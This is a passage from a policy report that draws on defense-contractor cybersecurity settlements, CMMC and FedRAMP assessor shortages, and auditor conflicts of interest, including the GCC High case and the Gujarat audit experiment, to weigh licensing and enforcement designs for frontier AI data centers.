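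Raytheon allegedly had no security plan for an internal system that it used on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021. In March 2024, its parent sold the business to what became Nightwing. According to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the $8.4 million settlement covers both companies, even though the alleged conduct came before the sale. A data center license would similarly need to cover both seller and buyer, or an operator could shed its liability by selling the site.

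Consultants told ILC Dover, a space suit maker, in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that it was missing dozens of security controls, according to The Legal 500. The government estimated that those findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21, if ILC had kept the security plans needed to calculate a score. Even the second score would have been far from compliance. ILC's affiliate, ILC Astrospace, posted no assessment. The parent company said it had fixed the problems before the settlement (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*).

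The Illumina case concerned a product, the company's DNA sequencing machines. The government alleged that Illumina sold them to federal agencies with vulnerable software while falsely claiming that the software met international and NIST standards. The Justice Department does not allege in *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that anyone exploited the flaws. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, allegedly misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in several federal contracts. It fought a former employee's suit for years before settling on the second day of trial, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*.

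The table lists these cases along with those of LOGZONE and Johnson Controls. Johnson Controls allegedly lacked adequate security plans on 25 contracts for heating, cooling and other building services. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) describes that settlement. The last column shows the time from the earliest alleged conduct to the settlement.

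| Company, year settled | Amount | Alleged conduct | How the case began | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented compliance in federal contracts | Former employee sued, 2015 | At least 7 |
| Penn State, 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls and misstated repair dates, 2018–2023 | Former chief information officer of a university lab sued, 2022 | About 6 |
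| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | Missing controls and a false score, 2018–2023 | Whistleblower sued, 2023 | About 7 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | No security plan for an internal system, 2015–2021 | Former engineering director sued, 2021 | About 10 |
| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Vulnerable products and false claims about standards, 2016–2023 | Former director sued, 2023 | About 9 |
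| Georgia Tech, 2025 | $875,000 | False score in 2020, missing antivirus tools until 2021 | Two former security staff sued, 2022 | About 5, from the score |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | Missing controls and a false score, 2021–2025 | DIBCAC assessment, 2024 | About 5 |
| ILC Dover, 2026 | $13 million | Missing controls, plans and assessments, 2018–2024 | Former security director sued | Almost 9 |
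| Johnson Controls, 2026 | $5 million | Inadequate security plans and access control, 2018–2025 | Two whistleblowers sued separately | Almost 9 |

### Does the threat of a suit keep companies honest?

The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in calling the Act a failed deterrent, but the numbers mostly support it.

Eighteen settlements in five years is few when, by Redspin's count, more than 100,000 companies needed evaluation under CMMC. Fewer than one in 5,000 of them has paid a settlement. Most may have done nothing wrong, but if one in ten had seriously misreported its security, only about one in 550 of those offenders would have settled.

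Full compliance costs $350,000 or more, by the internal government estimate, and a contractor could save that money by cheating. In the example above, Harlan would settle for about $1.6 million if the Justice Department doubled the $800,000 loss. On average, an owner who considered only these sums would save money by cheating unless the chance of getting caught exceeded $350,000 divided by $1.6 million, or about 22 percent. The actual chance seems to be far lower. Few owners decide on this basis alone, and the calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and damage to the owner's reputation, but those losses would have to be very large to make compliance cheaper than cheating.

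The settlements are tiny for the biggest companies. Raytheon's parent, RTX, had sales of about $80 billion in 2024, so the $8.4 million settlement is roughly an hour's revenue. A settlement can hurt a small firm much more. LOGZONE received only about $682,000 under its two Navy contracts and agreed to pay back three-quarters of that. The law deters a company like LOGZONE more than one like RTX, and the operators of frontier AI data centers are closer in size to RTX.

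Most of the delay in these cases came before anyone sued. The Raytheon whistleblower sued six years after the alleged conduct began, and the case took four more years to settle. The Illumina suit came after about seven years, and the case took two more. Before each suit, either nobody outside the company knew about the problem or nobody who knew was willing to sue. A faster legal process wouldn't shorten that period, but regular outside checks might.

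Defenders of the Act reply that insiders see things that no visiting auditor will find. Whistleblowers started the cases behind 11 of the 17 settlements that Arnold & Porter counted, and they typically had jobs that included security or information technology. ILC's former security director says he raised his concerns internally and that the company took no steps to address them. A week-long inspection might have found the same missing plans, but it seems that no inspector visited ILC between 2018 and 2024. Self-attestation also makes these suits possible, because a whistleblower can compare a signed score with what the company's engineers wrote.

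Enforcement has also sped up. LOGZONE settled in June 2026. Honeywell Aerospace agreed on September 1 to pay $2,042,518 over cybersecurity requirements in a Pentagon contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). ILC Dover and Johnson Controls settled within ten days of each other in November. The Justice Department has pursued owners as well as contractors. Aero Turbine, a California contractor, and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, shared a $1.75 million settlement, and both got credit for cooperating.

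This is a good reason to keep whistleblower suits but not to rely on them alone, because an insider must know about the problem, recognize it as a violation, and accept likely damage to their career. The rewards vary widely. Aerojet's whistleblower, who litigated the case himself, received $2.61 million. A former quality-control manager at Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, received $65,291, according to the Justice Department. ILC's former security director received $2.35 million. He also claimed that the company had fired him for speaking up, and ILC appears to have settled that claim for $180,000.

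The Act would not help with the forgotten backup link at Tamarack. Nobody there knows about the link, so nobody can blow the whistle, and the operator's statements about its security aren't knowingly false. A prosecutor might argue that an operator that never mapped its own network was reckless, but probably only after the theft. A defense contractor's payment at least compensates the government for security it paid for and didn't get, but no payment can retrieve a stolen model.

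### The constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits

The deterrent also depends on letting whistleblowers sue in the government's name, which some judges consider unconstitutional. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal district judge in Florida, dismissed a whistleblower's suit against a group of medical providers. Mizelle reasoned that anyone bringing such a suit exercises executive power, so the Constitution requires them to be properly appointed as an officer of the United States, and the whistleblower had not been.

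The opposing argument is mostly historical. The first Congresses passed several laws that let private people sue on the government's behalf, which suggests that the generation that wrote the Constitution saw no problem with such laws. Supporters add that the Justice Department can take over or dismiss a suit, so the whistleblower remains under government control. Several federal appeals courts had accepted arguments like these before 2024. The whistleblower and the government appealed the Florida decision, which doesn't bind judges in other cases.

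Cybersecurity cases have continued since the ruling, and both settlements of November 2026 came from whistleblower suits. But if the Supreme Court adopted Mizelle's view, the government would have to find and bring every case itself. By Arnold & Porter's count, the initiative would have lost nearly two-thirds of its settlements without whistleblower suits. Contractors would still face legal risk for signing a false score, but far fewer people could take action over one. A country that relied on self-attestation to license data centers would then have a weaker check than it had planned for.

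### Penalties for an operator that takes no government money

Tamarack presents a more basic difficulty because it has only private customers and does not bill the government. If its chief executive signed a false statement about weight security to obtain a compute license, the deception would be serious, but the government would have paid nothing.

There are partial exceptions. An operator that rents capacity to a federal agency, or hosts a service that agencies buy, could make false claims under those contracts. The Act also covers false statements made to avoid paying money owed to the government, so an operator that lied to reduce a license fee might be liable. But a lie about who can enter the server room wouldn't ordinarily reduce a fee.

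Congress could extend the Act to license statements, but damages are set at three times the government's loss, which would be zero. A similar problem can arise with contractors. Crowell & Moring (2024) noted that the Penn State agreement, unlike nearly all the others, mentions no restitution, and suggested that without a breach the government may have struggled to show actual damages. The penalties in a licensing law should therefore not depend on proof of financial loss.

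**False-statement offenses.** Federal criminal law already punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, with up to five years in prison. The offense doesn't depend on a claim for government money, so it would apply to a license application from the first day. Individuals can go to prison for it, which matters in a company that could pay almost any fine. But prosecutors must prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, and an executive can usually say that the engineers supplied the facts. A licensing law could make that defense harder by requiring the signer to describe what inquiries were made, who tested each condition, and when. Chief executives have had a comparable duty since 2002, when federal law began requiring them to certify their companies' financial reports and the internal controls behind them.

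If the law allows it, a regulator can impose **civil penalties** without proving intent, so they are the only penalty on this list that could apply to an honest mistake. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation is only about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at that law's size threshold. A daily penalty would grow the longer a violation lasted. At $100,000 a day, Tamarack would owe $73 million for the backup link it left open for two years.

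If Tamarack's own staff discovered the link and reported it, a penalty running from the day of installation would punish the company for looking, and the next operator might look less carefully. The law could charge much less, or nothing, for problems that an operator finds and reports promptly, and count the full daily penalty from the date when a reasonable inspection would have found the link. The Justice Department already does something similar when it lowers the damages multiplier for contractors that report their own violations.

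A regulator that controls a license can suspend it within days, while the settlements in the table took years. Suspension would also cost a frontier facility far more than any fine in the table, because expensive chips would sit idle. A regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend a license, especially if hospitals or government agencies depend on services running at the site. Threatening smaller steps would be more credible. The regulator could forbid Tamarack to install new chips, begin another large training run or accept new customers until it capped the link.

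A licensing law could pay informants without letting them sue. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Officials decide whether to bring the case, so the constitutional objection to private suits doesn't arise. On the same terms, a $73 million penalty against Tamarack would earn the informant between $7.3 million and $21.9 million. An award that large may be necessary, because an engineer at an AI company may hold stock worth more than most awards in the cybersecurity cases.

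The law would also have to protect informants from dismissal and give them a secure way to report. Federal court files, even under seal, are a poor place for a complaint that explains how to reach Tamarack's model weights, and few local lawyers could store one safely. The licensing agency would need its own protected channel and staff who could act on a report before anyone else learned of the weakness.

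## Assessor shortages and certification backlogs

Outside assessors can correct false scores only if there are enough of them to visit the companies. Kirsten Davies suspended Phase 2 in July 2026, blaming compliance costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity," MeriTalk reports. The Cyber AB, which authorizes the assessment firms, says it was on course to have enough firms. The published figures give both sides some support, because the supply of assessors was small but growing quickly.

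### Firms, assessors and certificates

In December 2025 there were 92 authorized C3PAOs, according to GAO. Another 28 firms were seeking authorization. Half had passed DIBCAC's security assessment and were waiting for the Cyber AB to authorize them, and the other half were still waiting for DIBCAC. Of the 633 certified assessors, 290 held the higher grade of lead assessor.

The numbers changed in two later counts. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a timeline kept by a compliance software vendor, gives figures from a Cyber AB public meeting in March, and the Cyber AB gave its own totals in its August letter to the Pentagon.

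| Date | C3PAOs | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates issued | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | No figure | GAO |
| March 30, 2026 | 103 | No figure | 1,074 | Secureframe |
| August 14, 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000, since early 2025 | The Cyber AB |

In eight months the number of firms grew by about a fifth and the number of assessors by about three-quarters. The average firm grew from seven assessors to ten, so a count of firms understates how fast capacity grew. The comparison is rough because GAO got its figures from Pentagon officials and the Cyber AB rounded its own.

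### What 80,000 contractors would need

About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026). A certificate lasts three years, so assessors would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year. That is about 240 for each of the 110 assessment firms, or nearly five a week.

The firms have never come close to that. From the end of March to mid-August 2026 they issued roughly 930 certificates, a pace of about 2,500 a year, or 22 per firm. Certifying 80,000 companies at that pace would take 32 years. Certificates expire after three years, so at that pace only about 7,500 companies could hold a valid one at any time.

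But no general rule yet required these certificates, so the pace also reflects how many companies wanted one and were ready. Smith cites a report by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, that only 1 percent of the defense industrial base was fully prepared in October 2025. If that is even roughly right, many companies would have failed an assessment then.

A better estimate of capacity starts with the number of assessors. CMMC requires three on each team, though the Cyber AB favors reducing that to two. This report has no published figure for the average length of an assessment, so the table below uses three possible lengths. It assumes that each team works only on these assessments for 48 weeks a year and that all 80,000 companies want a certificate.

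| Working time per assessment | Assessors needed, three per assessment | Assessors needed, two per assessment |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| Two weeks | 3,300 | 2,200 |
| Three weeks | 5,000 | 3,300 |

The 1,100 assessors in August 2026 would be enough only in the easiest case. In the middle row, the program would need three times as many, or twice as many with the smaller teams. These estimates are probably a little high for teams of three, because one member does quality control and doesn't need to be there throughout. They are too low if many assessors also work as consultants, which seems likely in a market where certification has been voluntary.

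Two critics, federal technology sales consultant Trey Hodgkins and Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, say the program needs thousands of C3PAOs, according to Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*. At ten assessors per firm, 2,000 firms would employ 20,000 people, four times the highest figure in the table. But Hodgkins and Greenwalt mainly want lower fees, which more competition might bring even if most of the assessors were underused.

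Demand is just as uncertain. Payam Pourkhomami, who runs the IT company OSIbeyond, puts the number of companies that need Level 2 at 100,000, which would raise the annual total to about 33,300 assessments. Clearer marking of CUI would lower the total by about 3,300 for every 10,000 companies found not to hold such data. Reassessments after significant network changes would raise it, by 8,000 if one company in ten needed one each year.

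Demand would also have arrived gradually. According to Secureframe, third-party requirements could start to appear in new solicitations on November 10, 2026. Existing contracts would not have changed partway through, so most of the 80,000 companies would not have needed a certificate that day.

### Waiting times and prices

In early May 2026, six months before Phase 2 was due, the assessment firm Redspin said its next opening was around November. Thomas Graham, a senior Redspin consultant, said earlier slots often came up and that booking six to ten months ahead wasn't unusual for a program of this size. He thought the wait helped companies because they could use it to finish documents and rehearse interviews. Pourkhomami, whose company does not perform CMMC assessments, also denied that waits were long. He said companies need at least three months to prepare anyway, and that he would worry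 if the wait reached 18 months.

Both men sell services in this market, and Graham has an obvious reason to describe a full calendar as normal. Redspin's workload is also hard to judge. Graham said the company had completed more than 1,000 assessments, but that figure almost certainly includes other kinds of assessment, since all the C3PAOs together had issued only 1,074 certificates by the end of March.

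A company with no deadline might tolerate a six-month wait, but the wait could have grown quickly under Phase 2. If 1,000 companies a month had started asking for assessments, less than half of what a steady three-year cycle would bring, and the firms had completed 250 a month, the queue would have grown by 750 companies a month. If Harlan Tool, the machine shop, had joined after six months, it would have found 4,500 companies ahead of it. It would have waited 18 months, the point at which Pourkhomami would worry, and the bracket contract would have gone to another company by then.

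The available price estimates come mostly from sources with a commercial interest. Hodgkins said many small businesses pay $50,000 to $100,000 for the assessment and the consulting beforehand. PreVeil puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium company. It blames the price on the three-assessor rule and on assessors who bill by the hour for checks that hardly vary between companies.

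When the Pentagon announced the suspension, it cited Small Business Administration cost estimates of $593,800 for a small company that needs a third-party certificate and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The difference of about $205,000 is at least four times PreVeil's price for an assessment, so lower assessment fees would remove only part of the extra cost.

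### What slows the supply

To become a certified CMMC assessor, a candidate must first qualify as a certified professional, which involves training and an examination. Certified professionals can work on assessments, but a certified assessor makes the final decisions. A lead assessor also needs five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit, plus a recognized qualification. The lead grade is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since nearly half the assessors already held it in December 2025 and each team needs only one lead.

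The supply of beginners looks better, with the number of certified professionals rising from 1,339 in December 2025 to over 2,000 by August. Many of them may never become assessors, because the same qualification is useful to consultants who help companies prepare for assessment.

The Cyber AB says the federal background investigation that professionals and assessors must pass has also created a bottleneck. Trained people with the right experience may have to wait for the government to complete it before they can join a team, and hiring more instructors would not shorten that wait.

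New firms also have to wait for DIBCAC and then for the Cyber AB. In December, 14 candidates were at each stage, so neither stood out as the worse delay. Over the next eight months, the number of authorized firms rose by about two a month. This slow growth is less alarming because existing firms can expand without repeating either step.

Faster approval would carry a risk, because the approval office had already skipped some of its checks. In some cases, according to Mondaq's *DOD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*, nobody had formally confirmed that a firm's team included both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. In its audit, the DoD Inspector General recommended a quality assurance process to confirm that each candidate had met every requirement before it could assess anyone. The responsible officials only partly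 agreed with the audit, and five of its ten recommendations were unresolved when it came out.

Policy did at least as much damage as procedure. Firms and individuals who answered the Pentagon's 2020 call to become assessors then waited through what the Cyber AB calls a three-year rulemaking pause. They had to pay for training and secure networks before they could sell any certifications. Certification began in earnest in early 2025, and 18 months later the Pentagon suspended the requirement that was supposed to create most of the demand.

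The Pentagon gave the assessor shortage as a reason for the suspension, but the suspension also makes the shortage harder to fix, because firms will now hesitate to train more assessors. Voluntary demand for certification has reduced the effect. MeriTalk reports that in Redspin's summer survey, only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their prime contractors had paused the requirement, although 20.3 percent of respondents had paused spending on certification.

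Assessors who qualify now may also have to learn a new version of the security standard before they do much paid work under the current one. CMMC still uses Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST issued Revision 3 in May 2024. The Pentagon's regulatory agenda for 2026 listed a rule to adopt Revision 3, but Secureframe had found no published version by late August. Cyber AB officials told GAO that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after the government settles the rules.

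### GAO's warning and the Cyber AB's forecast

In a March 2026 report, GAO checked the Pentagon's planning documents for seven elements of a complete strategy and found six. The Pentagon had not properly addressed outside factors that could stop the program from working, most clearly the supply of private assessors. GAO also cited changes in NIST's standard and the possibility that small companies might leave defense work because of the cost.

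Pentagon officials said they hadn't assessed these factors because the department couldn't control them. They also said they hadn't known they needed to document them. The first explanation is weak. The department made assessment by private firms a condition of its contracts, and although it can't control how many people apply for training, it can forecast demand and plan for a shortage. GAO made the same point, citing the Pentagon's risk management guide, which calls for contingency plans for external risks.

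The officials' fallback was to waive the assessment requirement, in whole or in part, which a January 2025 memo allowed senior acquisition officials to do. GAO objected that waivers do not reduce the shortage. The memo ruled out waivers for work restricted to contractors cleared for classified information, so their subcontractors would still have needed assessments even if no assessor was available. GAO also warned that granting many waivers could undermine the program's purpose of verifying that companies protect the data.

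The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document these factors and plan for them. Four months later it suspended the requirement for everyone. In practice the suspension went further than the waivers GAO had worried about, which would have left the requirement in place for companies without a waiver.

The Cyber AB said in its letter to the Pentagon that the program was on pace to have enough C3PAOs and assessors by the end of 2028, when the original three-year rollout would have finished. The letter gives no calculation. The program gained nearly 60 assessors a month between December 2025 and August 2026, and at that rate it would have about 2,750 by the end of 2028.

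That would be enough if each assessment takes two assessors two weeks, but not if it takes three assessors two weeks. The forecast is therefore plausible, but it depends on a rule change that the Cyber AB requested in the same letter. It is also of little use for 2027, when third-party requirements would have spread through new contracts while the program was still short of people. Davies had better grounds for delaying the rollout than for concluding that the model couldn't grow.

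### FedRAMP's sponsors and reviewers

FedRAMP has also had long queues, though it covers only hundreds of cloud services, compared with tens of thousands of defense contractors, and its assessors have been in business for more than a decade. Its delays came mainly from government offices.

The first obstacle to FedRAMP authorization was finding a sponsor. FedRAMP's statistics don't measure how long that took, because a company that gave up after a year of looking never filed an application.

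The second was FedRAMP's own review after the agency had signed. In August 2025 GSA announced that FedRAMP had authorized more than 100 services so far that fiscal year, over twice the previous year's total, and that the wait had dropped from more than a year to about five weeks. No program can double its supply of experienced testers within a year, so most of the earlier delay at this stage must have come from how the government reviewed the files. The figures are GSA's own, and the five weeks exclude the time a company spent finding a sponsor, preparing documents and getting through the agency's review.

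Some recognized 3PAOs seem to have had too little work, since FedRAMP needed a rule called "Actually Do Assessments." Assessors, engineering and paperwork all added to the cost of obtaining an authorization. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported estimates of that cost ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

Without sponsors, the queue under FedRAMP 20x depends much more on FedRAMP's own reviewers. They had issued eight full certifications by early November 2026, but the final rules were only four months old, so that count is a poor guide to next year's pace. FedRAMP wants thousands of certifications, and issuing even 1,000 a year would mean about 20 every week. Automated evidence might make that possible, but probably not if reviewers have to read each provider's explanation of its own tests.

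The redesign could also create a new staffing shortage in FedRAMP, because assessment firms now need engineers who can judge automated checks, and cloud companies want to hire the same engineers.

### Shortages of people and single gates

More private assessors would probably shorten only one of the two kinds of delay. If their number doubled, most companies that were ready for assessment under CMMC's planned rollout would probably get their certificates sooner. Under FedRAMP's old process, a company without a sponsor would have waited just as long.

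Training new assessors takes months, and there is no quick way to gain three years of audit experience, although firms can recruit people who gained it in other fields. A government office can clear a backlog faster than a program can produce new assessors, by adding staff, changing its procedure or checking less. Checking less is the cheapest of these options and the hardest for outsiders to notice. CMMC appears to be short of assessors, but part of the shortage is a government backlog, because some candidates are still waiting for an agency to finish their background investigations.

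A program is also more vulnerable to disruption at steps that only one office handles. If one C3PAO closes, its clients can hire another, but if DIBCAC stopped assessing candidates during a government shutdown, no new C3PAO could enter the program. Similarly, if a licensing office stopped work, every applicant for a compute license would have to wait.

A few dozen frontier facilities would need far fewer assessments than CMMC does, but Tamarack and all its competitors would need a decision from the same office. An operator with a finished building full of idle chips would press that office for a waiver. The licensing law could limit the damage by setting a deadline for the decision and a default outcome if the office misses it. For instance, the law might then let Tamarack run ordinary commercial work but not store a frontier model's weights until someone had tested the cap on its storage.

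## Conflicts of interest when the assessed company pays

An assessor has more reason to please its clients when it is short of work. In May 2026, Redspin's next opening was six months away, so failing one machine shop and losing its business would hardly have hurt the firm. The Pentagon has since suspended the requirement that was supposed to bring assessors most of their work.

This pressure can affect assessments even when nobody lies or offers a bribe. Suppose two assessment firms (C3PAOs) each quote Harlan Tool $45,000. The owner of a similar shop mentions that the first firm failed him because his shop-floor staff had no multifactor login, while the second accepted his explanation that they all worked in one locked room. Harlan hires the second firm. The first loses a $45,000 fee now and probably another in three years, when the certificate expires.

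Assessors can get repeat work sooner under FedRAMP because providers need an assessment every year. Microsoft told ProPublica that it used one firm, Kratos, for its initial FedRAMP and Pentagon authorizations and for the annual assessments that followed.

An assessor may favor the client even without thinking about the next contract. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

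GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that having the client pay creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. A lenient assessment does less damage under FedRAMP than under CMMC, where no official reviews the findings before the C3PAO issues a certificate.

### The independence rules

Both programs have rules against the more obvious conflicts. The CMMC rules come from 32 CFR Part 170 and the agreement each C3PAO signs with the Cyber AB.

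| Safeguard | CMMC | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between advising a client and assessing it | Three years | Two years |
| Who vets the assessment firm | The Cyber AB, after DIBCAC tests the firm's network | A2LA accredits it, then FedRAMP recognizes it |
| Who reviews a finished assessment | A certified assessor at the same firm who was not on the team | FedRAMP's reviewers and the customer agency |
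| Heaviest penalty for the firm | Loss of authorization | Loss of recognition, permanent the second time |

The waiting periods stop a firm from assessing a company it has recently advised, but two firms could still trade clients, each assessing the companies the other has prepared. Each would then have a reason to go easy on the other's work.

C3PAOs must also follow a Code of Professional Conduct, enforced by the Cyber AB, that requires them to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, report complete results and report violations of the code. CMMC's internal quality reviewer must stay off the assessment team but still works for the firm that wants to keep the client, so the review is weaker than it looks.

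The appeals process could push assessors toward leniency. If Harlan fails and appeals, the assessor has to spend unpaid hours defending the result. But if Harlan passes when it shouldn't, nobody who knows about the mistake has a reason to appeal.

The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, has the same conflict of interest. The Pentagon pays it nothing, and it collects application and activation fees from the firms it oversees, so expelling a firm would reduce its income. Part 170 addresses personal conflicts at the Cyber AB by requiring departing directors and staff to stay out of CMMC work for a year, but it leaves these fees in place.

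None of these rules changes who chooses the assessor or who pays the fee.

### The CMMC accreditation body's record

The accreditation body had a conflict-of-interest dispute before it authorized any C3PAOs. In September 2020 its website advertised partnerships to companies for up to $500,000. Critics called this pay-to-play, since the body would soon decide which companies could sell assessments. It withdrew the offer, and its chairman, Ty Schieber, and another director, Mark Berman, left the board that month. The body was then working under a memorandum of understanding it had signed with the Pentagon in March. The formal contract followed in November, according to GAO.

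The Pentagon's contract with the Cyber AB required it to meet ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for the competence and impartiality of accreditation bodies, by April 30, 2023. The Cyber AB missed the deadline. The Pentagon's inspector general received a hotline complaint about this in September and confirmed it. In November 2023 the Pentagon moved the deadline to two years after the revised program took effect, which is December 2026. The Cyber AB was therefore authorizing assessors for years before it had to meet the impartiality standard.

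The inspector general's staff also documented the gaps in the Cyber AB's vetting of assessors. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) covers 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. Each firm had to meet 12 requirements. The auditors found no problem with ten of them, including the background checks and the review of foreign ownership. The other two concerned conduct and staff:

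- The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of the firms. Its chief executive suggested that the papers had gone missing in a move to a new computer system.
- At four firms, it hadn't verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. The Cyber AB said it didn't think the job needed technical skills.
- To confirm that assessors and quality leads really worked for a firm, it asked for their business email addresses and checked that they matched the firm's usual format. A former employee whose account was still open would have passed this check.

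The Cyber AB can expel a firm for breaking the code, but the auditors concluded that it couldn't enforce that penalty against a firm whose signed copy was missing.

These official findings concern the vetting of assessors rather than the honesty of their assessments, and the auditors did not report that any of the 11 firms had been lenient with a client. They also picked a small sample from an early period, when no contract yet required a certificate. The Pentagon later said that the Cyber AB had obtained all the signed papers and that every C3PAO would have to be reauthorized before assessing anyone under the revised program.

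DIBCAC's part of the process worked better. In December 2022, it found that one candidate had failed to implement 23 of the 110 requirements, and it upheld that result when the company appealed. But DIBCAC tests only whether a firm can protect its clients' files, so passing is little evidence that the firm will fail a client that deserves to fail.

The Cyber AB has since given up one of its roles. In December 2025 it announced that its subsidiary would hand over the certification of individual assessors to ISACA, an established professional association.

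### What Microsoft's assessors reportedly told FedRAMP

The most detailed account of a paid assessor under pressure is ProPublica's reporting on GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government work. ProPublica used internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some of the events are documented, while others come from the recollections of unnamed people.

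An outside firm assessed GCC High for Microsoft, and the Justice Department approved the product for its own use in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers began work that April. They asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, starting with the email service. Microsoft said the request was too challenging, and over the next three years it never produced diagrams that satisfied the reviewers. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for such drawings, so something was always missing.

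FedRAMP encouraged assessment firms to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in their official reports. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, both hired by Microsoft, did so in 2020. They allegedly said it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a sufficient assessment.

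Kratos denies this. It told ProPublica that it stands by its official assessment and recommendation of GCC High, that it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and that it doesn't regard its talks with FedRAMP as a back channel. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft said it knew of no back channel and had always responded to its assessors' requests.

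If the reviewer is right, the fee affected what the assessors were willing to put in writing. FedRAMP learned of the problem, but an agency official who read only the formal report would not have. GSA says that assessors should report such concerns as formal findings so that the provider can fix them. That procedure is correct, but FedRAMP knew that assessors might not follow it, so it set up the confidential route.

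FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that the program should accept the conclusions of the Justice Department and the assessor. He later told ProPublica that a regulator that chooses its auditors and then refuses their answers should take the matter up with the auditors. He has a point, because a government that accredits an assessor gives companies a reason to expect that it will accept the assessor's results. A licensing law would therefore need to explicitly allow the agency to reject them.

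A new FedRAMP team took up the file in 2024. It got through only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because several agencies already depended on it. It attached conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. (The Cyber AB keeps its own sensitive files on GCC High.)

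Microsoft has called ProPublica's reporting flawed and says that agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP carried out a comprehensive technical review. ProPublica found no public sign of a prosecution over GCC High. Its reporting doesn't show that GCC High is insecure, because the reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether it was secure.

The case also suggests that replacing paid assessors with officials would not solve the problem. FedRAMP's reviewers were not paid by Microsoft and raised the right objections, but their program still gave in and approved GCC High. The Justice Department, which was already using the product, sided with Microsoft. Its technology chief, Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High, went to work for Microsoft in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the decisions on GCC High. A licensing agency could avoid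 part of this problem by not letting Tamarack operate until its review is finished, because a site that already has customers is much harder to turn down.

### A client accused of deceiving its assessors

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Danielle Hillmer, a former Accenture manager who allegedly deceived the third-party assessors of a cloud platform sold to federal agencies. According to the General Services Administration's inspector general, the indictment alleges that Hillmer falsely claimed the platform met the FedRAMP High baseline and Pentagon requirements, although people had repeatedly warned her that it lacked access controls, logging and monitoring. During audits in 2020 and 2021 she allegedly hid defects from the assessors and told others to conceal the system's true state in tests and demonstrations.

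Six agencies used the platform or planned to, under contracts worth about $250 million, according to the law firm WSGR. Hillmer has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations are unproven. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture. The company says it found the problem in an internal review and reported it to the government, according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025).

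If the allegations are true, the assessors' independence was not enough. Even an honest assessor can reach the wrong answer after seeing only a staged demonstration. The fee might also matter, since a firm that hopes to be hired again next year has less reason to insist on logging in and checking for itself. At Tamarack, an assessor should be able to choose which cables to trace.

### The Gujarat experiment

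Duflo and colleagues measured how much more honestly pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported when their clients didn't choose or pay them. The evidence so far, which consists of incentives, paperwork and disputed accounts, can't show how large that effect is.

Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

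Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably did not take them.

All 473 plants eligible for these private audits in two heavily polluted regions entered the experiment, which lasted two years. In each region the researchers randomly assigned half the plants to a new arrangement:

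1. The researchers chose the auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
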